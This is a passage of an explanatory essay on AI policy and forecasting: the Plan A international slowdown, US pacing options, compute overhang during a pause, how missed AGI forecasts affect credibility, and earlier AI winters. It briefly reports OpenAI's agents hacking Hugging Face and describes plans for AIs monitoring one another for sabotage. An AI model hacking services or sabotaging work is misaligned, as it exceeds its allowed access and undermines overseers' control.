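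Companies would also have to publish almost everything about their AI research, though customers' conversations would stay private. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence supports this because outside scientists could find dangers they would not have known to ask about. It also warns that companies would lose valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead, so a more limited system of auditors is more likely.

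Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy for the UK government, objects that this machinery would give governments powerful tools for repression. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group replies that a US president can already take control of AI companies or block their models, and that publication would let everyone see what only governments can see now. This reply addresses secrecy better than it addresses power, because permanent inspections would make routine use of a power now rarely used and kept for emergencies.

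**The added years** are for using AI to help make AI safe. The two countries would raise the permitted level of capability together and, in the mid-2030s, hold it at about the level of the best human experts. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says AIs from different companies would then first watch one another for signs of sabotage. Next, researchers would adjust the training until they understood why their AIs behaved honestly. Finally, huge numbers of these AIs would look for methods that still worked on superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't find them in a decade.

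Plan A would therefore delay superintelligence much more than transformative AI. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, well past Ord's threshold of half of all people being unemployable. The plan also conflicts with Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and so would ban the expert-level AIs that Plan A relies on.

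The slowdown ends around 2040, once governments are confident that their AIs are safe. They give the AIs the final say over a few matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons, and then allow superintelligence. Kokotajlo says governments could extend the pause if they had not solved the problem by then. But Alexander expects a pause to get harder to maintain each year, because treaties collapse, hidden projects advance, and better chips and algorithms let smaller groups train dangerous AI. He thinks the world should finish within a decade or two.

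*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how the two countries would watch and deter each other but not how they would decide what to ban. This matters most at the end, when the two governments may disagree about whether superintelligence is safe. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt with no fixed end date, which would last until superintelligence can be developed safely.

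According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI Futures Project's own members give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens.

### Starting with American rules

Kokotajlo now thinks it might have been better to begin with US regulation and approach China afterwards. Many Americans want AI regulation whatever China does, and Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing the United States would slow both. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four options. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving down the list, but using only one of the two middle options.

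| Option | What companies must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to serve customers | They could still prepare training data and make models cheaper to run |
| Shares of computing power | Use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less dangerous |
| Older research assistants | Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
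| Limit on risk | Stay below a level of catastrophic risk that outside assessors estimate | Companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a government could punish companies it disliked |

Auditors with the same access as employees would enforce the rules. The group prefers the limit on risk if assessors can estimate risk well, and gives 1% per company per month as an example. Three companies at that limit would reach a combined risk of about 40% in 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the limit would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the total the same, so slower progress helps only if the monthly risk also falls.

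US rules alone would provide much less time than Plan A. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, and the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. A year could be enough to improve security against theft, but not to train a generation of researchers. The group wants strict limits to begin, at the latest, when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. In August, its members' median dates for this ranged from 2027 to 2030, and some favoured strict limits immediately.

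### What piles up during a pause

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a pause could make a later intelligence explosion much faster. Under Plan A, a deal would hold back software from about 2030 but let companies keep adding chips. On Davidson's reading, total computing power would be about 100 times greater by 2033 and 10,000 times greater by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040.

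New algorithms would also accumulate, because researchers would publish them even when governments banned their use, and a country that broke the deal could then apply all of them at once. One critic therefore wants to restrict the sharing of research. The AI Futures Project replies that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but is open to stricter rules if there is enough political support.

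The group's main proposal for dealing with the build-up of chips is to put each country's new data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States would build its data centres in a place such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build in a place such as Canada. New chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. If the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the number of chips they had before it.

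Davidson doubts that countries would carry out a threat to destroy the data centres of a rival that broke the deal. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. A country that attacked its rival's data centres would also expect to lose its own, along with much of its economy. Fear of retaliation, which discourages a first attack under nuclear deterrence, would here discourage a country from punishing the violation.

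Kokotajlo accepts that a country might back down. He wants destruction to be costly so that governments resort to it only to prevent something worse, and he thinks the world would still be safer after several years of careful work than if it had raced from the start. His argument is convincing if racing would probably end in disaster. It is much weaker if Naam is right that AI research can't sustain an intelligence explosion with today's computing power, because a pause that multiplied the world's chips might then create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

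Davidson tentatively favours a halt to building chips and factories while software improves slowly. Software progress is easier to steal, though, and smaller, more efficient models may reason in ways people can't read. Still, governments could add chips later if slow software progress proved too dangerous, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres once companies had built them.

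## What missed forecasts do to credibility

In a stall, the years that people in the field have named for transformative AI would pass without it, and this would hurt some of the five strategies more than others. Kosoy's group could keep working through a decade of ridicule because it needs only a few hundred thousand dollars a year and no votes, but a campaign for a ban needs votes and could not. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice doesn't depend on a date. People who plan for an early arrival are the most likely to name a year, but someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 has little reason to worry about their credibility in 2030. Ord does have a reason, because he puts more than half of his probability after 2036 and fears that a missed date would also discredit people who never named it.

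### GPT-5 and the White House

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared it to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. The journalist Garrison Lovely describes the letdown in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, published in Obsolete. GPT-5 got record benchmark scores, but it had bugs, OpenAI abruptly withdrew its older models, and many people found the new model worse in daily use.

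Two days after the release, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His argument was mostly about competition (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). Sacks said doomers had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, but the best models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another. He added that models needed heavy prompting and checking, and were "still at zero" in setting their own goals. He acknowledged that the race could change (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*). Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was blunter, calling the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

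But no forecast had reached its date. That spring, for example, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028. OpenAI had raised the expectations that GPT-5 failed to meet, but the two officials blamed people who wanted to regulate companies like OpenAI. Sacks's point about goals also looked weaker within a year, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reports that Sacks championed it, after months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Disappointment with GPT-5 probably didn't cause the order. Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) notes that Congress had already rejected a moratorium on such laws twice. The first attempt came before GPT-5, during the debate on that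 summer's budget bill. The disappointment gave officials a better argument for something they already wanted, but California still passed the first major American AI safety law in September, and Congress refused the moratorium again late in the year.

Federal policy then moved the other way in June 2026, when Trump asked companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls this a fundamental shift. She reports that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft, which was partly a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. But the new scheme was voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had finished its testing rules in August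 without publishing them.

By September, the White House was again dismissing the danger. After the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off new calls for reform, Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that the fears were "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration later that month for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

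Sacks rejected the warnings both when AI seemed disappointing and when it seemed alarming. A better forecasting record probably would not have changed his mind, but it would matter more to people without a settled position, such as many members of Congress.

### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could take over its own development during 2027. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the forecast history of two of the authors, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

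| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported on the last few changes. *The Guardian* said that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, and *The Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories. The authors replied that they had never been confident of 2027, and complained that reporters had compared their old most likely year with new figures that measured something else, such as a median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, but comparing 2027 with the end of 2030 made the change look like more than three. They accepted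 some of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians prominently.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts. They compared how fast each measurable quantity had moved with the pace in their scenario, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Most of their descriptions of what AI would be like were on schedule.

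The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category of predictions, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors deserve credit for leading with the less favorable number, though an outside grader would have been more convincing. In July 2026, they raised their estimate to about 75% based on new data. Even at 65% of the forecast pace, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecast would then have been about 50% too fast, but it would still have given readers roughly the right decade and probably the right presidential term.

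Both men then shortened their forecasts by about a year and a half in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median for when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR's study of Anthropic led the group to return its forecast to 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was now speeding up research five months ahead of the original scenario. They looked into why their model had missed this but reached no firm conclusion.

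The headline of their November post says that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 "after all". The text gives probabilities and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the headline leaves out both. If 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, critics will quote the headline.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Most recent forecasts have instead underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had predicted. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months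 would have worked well.

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, best score on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, best score on the LiveCodeBench Pro coding benchmark by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
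| *AI 2027*, yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, first AI solution to a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd himself had given the last event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. His review covers benchmarks and revenue much better than effects on ordinary life, where most forecasters correctly expected little change in employment or economic output. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say those effects are the ones that matter.

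Forecasters seem to lose less credibility for predicting too little progress than for predicting too much. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the breakthrough in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong, but there was no date on which to hold him to account. Critics can check a warning that names 2027 when that year comes, while a claim that something is far away can be proved wrong only when the thing arrives, and by then people have more urgent things to discuss.

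### Fears of crying wolf

In 2023, when leading AI scientists and politicians had begun to talk about extinction, a note on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that the concern might have gained attention too soon. According to the note, transformative AI was probably more than ten years away. By 2028, the public might have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly just as the real danger began. The note advised people to say openly that the arrival date was unknown, and to make friends with researchers who worked on AI's present harms, since they might look right in five years.

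One reply argued that AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would feel misled. The note's author agreed that this was a strong objection. Another reader thought impressive AI could make matters worse, because people who enjoyed using it would resent anyone who had tried to slow it down. So far the first reply has held up better, but it assumes that AI keeps improving, so it would not apply if progress stalled.

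When a forecast names a year, academics may intend it as a median, but Ord warns in his Forethought essay that most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people heard of the AI 2027 scenario and so many reporters treated it as a precise prediction.

Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, worries that forecasters who miss may reinterpret the prediction until it looks correct, for example by claiming that safety measures held AI back. Or they may keep moving the date, as Elon Musk has done for years with self-driving Teslas. Bouchard pointed to *AI 2027* and to the forecasting site Metaculus, whose date for AGI had slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. Much of Bouchard's evidence that AI could do little useful work is now out of date, and the *AI 2027*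 team's dates have since moved earlier again. But it is still worth asking when repeated small revisions add up to one large mistake.

Marcus has a different complaint, that warnings of imminent AGI do harm when people believe them. He argues that they gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. On this view, the warnings would first strengthen the companies and then leave the field without an audience by the time the real danger arrived.

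### What false alarms do to behaviour

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in weather warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, though the share varies from place to place. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for other differences among the tornadoes and the places they struck. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

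Surveys only partly support the idea that people stop listening after false alarms. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves when a warning came. But a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict what people thought the rate was, and they disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's actual rate and whether people took shelter. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take shelter.

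In a 2015 experiment, the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect whether people follow advice. Volunteers decided, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost far more. A computer advised the volunteers, and some groups received more false alarms than others. Those groups followed the advice less and made worse decisions, but lowering the false-alarm rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both the volunteers' decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

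A probability can help by showing why a precaution was worth taking even when it turns out to be unnecessary. If salt costs $1,000 and an untreated freeze costs $6,000, salting pays whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six. A manager who salts when the chance is 20% will waste the salt on four nights out of five and still be right to use it. If she hears only "salt the roads", those four nights look like mistakes. Joslyn and LeClerc found in 2012 that probabilities also made people trust a forecast more, and made them less reluctant to act when its errors grew.

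False alarms about AI probably damage credibility more than false tornado alarms do. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, but pausing AI would cost companies and their customers a great deal, so people will tolerate fewer false alarms about AI. Tornado warnings also come from one familiar agency and expire within hours, while AI warnings come from many people who disagree with one another and may take decades to test.

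There is little sign yet that missed forecasts have turned the public against action on AI. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) mentions a poll in which 68% of people backed a bill to slow AI down, more than a year after GPT-5. But someone can support such a bill because of jobs or electricity prices without believing claims about superintelligence. To measure how a missed forecast affects advocates' credibility, pollsters would have to ask about the advocates themselves before and after the forecast date passes.

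### How much trust a quiet year should cost

Probability theory shows how far trust in a source should fall when an event it forecast doesn't happen. Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be sound or alarmist. If it is sound, an event it gives a 30% chance does have a 30% chance. If it is alarmist, the true chance is 3%, whatever number it gives. The event would fail to happen 70% of the time with a sound source and 97% of the time with an alarmist one, so if it doesn't happen, her trust should fall from 50% to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.97), or about 42%. If the source had given the event a 95% chance, her trust should fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.97), or about 5%.

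| Probability the source gave | Trust if nothing happens | Trust if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 77% |
| 30% | 42% | 91% |
| 50% | 34% | 94% |
| 95% | 5% | 97% |

The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform experts before 2028. If that doesn't happen, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, this listener's trust should fall to between 27% and 40%. Someone who read only the headline about 2027 may have thought the forecast was closer to 95%, and would have good reason to stop listening.

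Modest forecasts still damage a source's credibility if the source keeps renewing them. If readers start out 50% confident that a source is reliable rather than alarmist, and it forecasts a 30% chance of an event each year, five years without the event reduce their confidence to 16%. This assumes that the event's real chance is 3% a year if the source is alarmist. If the source instead gives a single 30% forecast for all five years, and the 3% also covers the whole period, confidence falls only to 42%. Bouchard is right to be suspicious of a date that is always a few years away, even if each forecast sounded reasonable on its own.

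People inside the field may not notice the damage a missed forecast does to credibility. A supporter who begins with 90% trust in a source would still have 87% after a failed 30% forecast, but only 32% after a failed 95% forecast. A sceptic who begins with 10% trust would drop below 1% after the same failed 95% forecast, and almost nothing the source predicted later would change her mind.

In practice, listeners often don't reason this way, because they never hear the probability. They also confuse one source with another. Altman's promises about GPT-5, for example, counted against people who wanted to restrain him. Officials with a policy to defend can cite whichever missed forecast suits them. And a warning that leads to effective precautions looks just like a false alarm to anyone who doesn't know what the precautions prevented.

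### How to state a forecast

A forecaster can make misunderstanding less likely by giving probabilities for several dates, such as 25% by the end of 2028, 50% by 2032 and 20% after 2045. This is harder to turn into a headline, but listeners will know in advance from the last figure that a long wait would not prove her wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, said in 2023 that AGI might take 5 to 20 years, and nobody can fairly call that a miss before 2043. But a range that wide is nearly useless for planning without probabilities.

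Forecasters need to state any conditions from the start. If a forecaster says "60% by 2030 unless governments limit training" and governments do limit it, a listener has learned little about whether she was right. If she adds the condition afterwards, it looks like the excuse Bouchard described. A condition like "no substantial deliberate slowdown" is better than none, but people could argue for years over whether a three-month pause at one company counts.

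A public record helps people tell honest revision from endless postponement. A forecaster who can predict that she will push her date back next year should push it back now, so her revisions shouldn't always go the same way. Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier until 2022, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which is at least consistent with following the evidence. Short-term predictions also let people check a forecaster before the main date arrives. The grading would be more credible if the forecasters chose the averaging method beforehand and had someone else do it.

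Keeping the case for safety work separate from any date also helps. Most of the 20 people Lovely interviewed in 2025 had recently lengthened their timelines a little, and none had given up the cause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told him that the case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner said that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify a lot of work.

*AI 2027* probably reached so many people partly because it named a year, and a more cautious range would have had fewer readers. The table above also seems to favor understatement, since a source that gives an event a 30% chance loses little credibility if it doesn't happen and gains almost as much as a bolder source if it does. But a forecaster who believes 95% and says 30% to protect her reputation would leave people badly unprepared. Her understatement would also show up in a long enough record, because the events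 she gave 30% would happen almost every time.

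## What earlier AI winters did to research

AI researchers have lost funding and credibility after missed forecasts. Historians usually count two AI winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Researchers made large promises before each, but historians disagree about how much the broken promises contributed to the funding cuts, and one argues that the first winter never happened.

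### The review of machine translation

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It could handle only a small set of sentences chosen in advance, but Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. Over the next decade, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for research, mainly because they wanted to read Soviet science.

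By 1963 the three agencies wanted independent advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) said that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". People who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When the Georgetown project had people correct the machine's output, the whole process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The government also had plenty of translators. One service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month.

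The committee put government spending on machine translation at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer, because the total included computer equipment and research on other subjects. Reviewers feared that the report would end research on language, which ALPAC did not want, so Pierce added a statement recommending $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more than the government had been spending per year on machine translation, even by ALPAC's higher estimate.

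Most readers of the 1966 ALPAC report remembered only that machine translation had failed. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and interest in the subject became "something to keep quiet about". But he also thinks people exaggerate its effect. Harvard's project had already ended in 1964, and Georgetown's had received no money since 1963. The University of Texas continued until 1975 and started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

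ALPAC was right that the translations were poor but, in Hutchins's view, wrong to consider only what American scientists and officials needed. Companies and governments elsewhere had other uses for translation, and research continued in Europe and Japan. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, developed a system called Systran that the US Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission bought a few years later.

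### Lighthill's report

In Britain, the Science Research Council paid for most university research, including AI. By 1971 it was receiving more and more applications, and the AI group in Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, for a personal view of the field. Lighthill later charged £491.40 for 39 days' work.

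The council published his survey with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He thought the first two, advanced automation and computer models of the brain, had produced some respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped. The third, which he called "building robots", covered machines that imitated human abilities such as using language or stacking blocks. Its supporters justified it as a bridge between the other two. Lighthill thought that it had failed and that AI was not a single field without it.

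Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the **combinatorial explosion**, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider. If a program has ten choices at each step, it faces 100 sequences after two steps and 10 billion after ten. A computer 1,000 times as fast would let it look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill also mentioned letters from respected scientists saying that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He took these as a reason to check how earlier predictions had turned out.

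An introduction to the archived report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. The cut is hard to measure in pounds because the council paid for AI out of its computer science budget. Research continued on a smaller scale at Edinburgh, Sussex and a few other universities. The next large effort came out of a meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey Programme, a £350 million plan for British computing as a whole.

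Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, gives British science policy more weight in explaining the Lighthill report than many histories do, which treat the report as a judgment on AI's broken promises. He uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave Lighthill, its supposedly independent reviewer, a preliminary steer. He also traces the criticism to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Research meant to connect two other fields would do badly by that standard even if it was going well.

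The historian Thomas Haigh goes further, writing in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. This fits a 1982 letter that Agar cites, in which Lighthill told the council's chairman that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while "Michie moved to the sidelines".

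The policy explanation accounts well for why the council wanted a review and why Edinburgh suffered most, but the broken promises still mattered. Roger Needham, a computer scientist whose reply the council published alongside the survey, basically agreed with Lighthill, and many AI researchers had told Lighthill they were disappointed too. If AI had been producing useful machines, the council would have found it harder to get such a report or act on it.

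Lighthill was also wrong about some of what he dismissed. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". Within 24 years, a company was selling machines that read handwritten cheques.

### Tighter rules at DARPA

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or any promise of particular results. Congress then restricted the agency to research with a direct military purpose. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* dates this restriction to 1969, while Haigh dates it to 1973. According to Haigh, Congress acted because it was worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, and AI's performance had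 little to do with it.

DARPA's speech programme lost its funding even though one of its systems met the target. From 1971 the agency spent about $3 million a year on systems meant to understand speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. In 1976, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system reached the target. But it could handle only sentences built from a very restricted grammar, and DARPA declined to pay for a second phase.

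Haigh doubts that all this amounted to a winter. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group grew by about 23% a year, from 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report came out, to 3,500 by mid-1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Haigh suspects the cuts look larger in hindsight because they fell on a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs.

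These figures measure interest better than they measure funding, since joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. They still rule out a general collapse in the United States. The 1970s downturn was closer to a funding crisis for a few leading groups, with more serious setbacks in Britain and in machine translation.

### The boom in expert systems

The second winter followed a much larger boom in **expert systems**, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Engineers interviewed a doctor or a geologist, wrote down rules, tested them on real cases and corrected the mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led the approach, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could perform as well as a highly skilled professional.

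The most persuasive example of an expert system was XCON, which worked out how to configure computers for customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold tools for building expert systems, and two MIT spin-offs sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI.

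Governments joined in partly because they feared Japanese competition. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason logically and talk with people. Feigenbaum warned that the United States could lose the computer industry as it had lost television manufacturing. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. It promised Congress direct military uses, including a self-driving land vehicle.

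### A warning in 1984

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In it, Drew McDermott of Yale described a possible "AI Winter". In his worst case, self-driving vehicles would fail within five years, Japan would abandon its project, every start-up would go under, and researchers would hurriedly rename their work. He did not think this likely, but wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

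Roger Schank, also at Yale, explained how it might happen. Large companies were forming AI groups before there were enough trained people to staff them. When the groups produced less than expected, executives would complain to senior defence officials, who would lose faith in AI. Schank therefore worried about what businesses believed and thought newspapers hardly mattered. He also worried that so many researchers were leaving science to develop products. An official had told him that DARPA had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

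Ron Ohlander of DARPA was calmer, saying that the people running the government's AI programmes were level-headed and that funding was likely to continue once it had started. DARPA abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987.

### How the boom ended

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first. By 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough for most buyers, and desktop computers were improving quickly. By a common estimate, an industry worth half a billion dollars largely disappeared within about a year. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and its larger rival, Symbolics, followed in 1993.

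IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the fall in demand for expert systems to their dependence on special hardware that could not compete with desktop computers. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, gives more weight to maintenance. Companies bought the software to save on experts, then had to hire new experts to keep the rules up to date.

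DEC's own figures support Haigh. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $150,000 a year, the total was about $9 million, which DEC could easily afford out of savings of $40 million. A company with a tenth of the savings and half the staff would have lost money. Cheaper hardware would have helped that company, but it would still have had to pay the staff.

Strategic Computing faced less public scrutiny. Its speech research went well, but other projects disappointed, and federal budget cuts added to the pressure. Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, was sceptical of AI and cut it back, and the agency shifted its attention to high-performance computing. The programme spent about $1 billion in total, but what it funded changed greatly over time.

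Japan's Fifth Generation project ran until 1992 as planned, at a cost of about $400 million, whereas in McDermott's scenario Japan left it early. Its engineers built computers that ran logic programs quickly by using many processors at once, but ordinary machines had caught up and few companies wanted the new ones. The ministry offered the software free to anyone who could use it.

McDermott was right about the vehicle and the change of names, roughly right about the start-ups, and less right about universities. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, reports no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers. Grants became harder to win, which hurt students and young researchers most.

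### How long the money stayed away

| What lost support | When it fell | When it recovered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation in the United States | 1966 | About 1990, with new DARPA funding | 20–25 years |
| AI research in Britain | 1973 | 1983, with the Alvey Programme | 10 years |
| Speech understanding at DARPA | 1976 | 1984, under Strategic Computing | 8 years |
| AI generally, judged by conference attendance | 1986 | Early 2010s | About 25 years |

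Even the shortest of these gaps was longer than most doctorates, so a student who had just started could not wait for the funding to return. Two of the gaps lasted most of a career. The last row may exaggerate the damage, because some researchers went to robotics or computer vision conferences instead, and attendance had stopped falling by about 1999.

The gaps also varied by country. South Korea's AI funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American interest was falling.

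### How neural networks survived

Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, already had little support during the boom. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT had shown that networks with only one layer of adjustable connections could recognise few kinds of pattern, and most computer scientists had lost interest. In her 1983 AI textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed in two sentences attempts to train networks from a random start.

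In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a practical way to train networks with several layers. Their method, backpropagation, estimates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. It needed far more data and computing power than most researchers had. Neural networks attracted some interest in the early 1990s but remained a marginal research area for another twenty years.

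Permanent jobs let some researchers continue their work. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence. Yoshua Bengio worked in Montreal, Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano and, later, Yann LeCun at New York University. Their institutions paid their salaries, so none of them depended on a government deciding each year that AI was worth funding.

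**Useful products** supported other researchers. LeCun and Bengio helped develop a system at Bell Labs for reading handwritten digits. The US Postal Service supplied the training data because it wanted machines to read postcodes. In 1996, NCR put the technology into its cheque-reading machines. This was a narrow use, but it showed that neural networks could be useful at a time when few people expected much of them.

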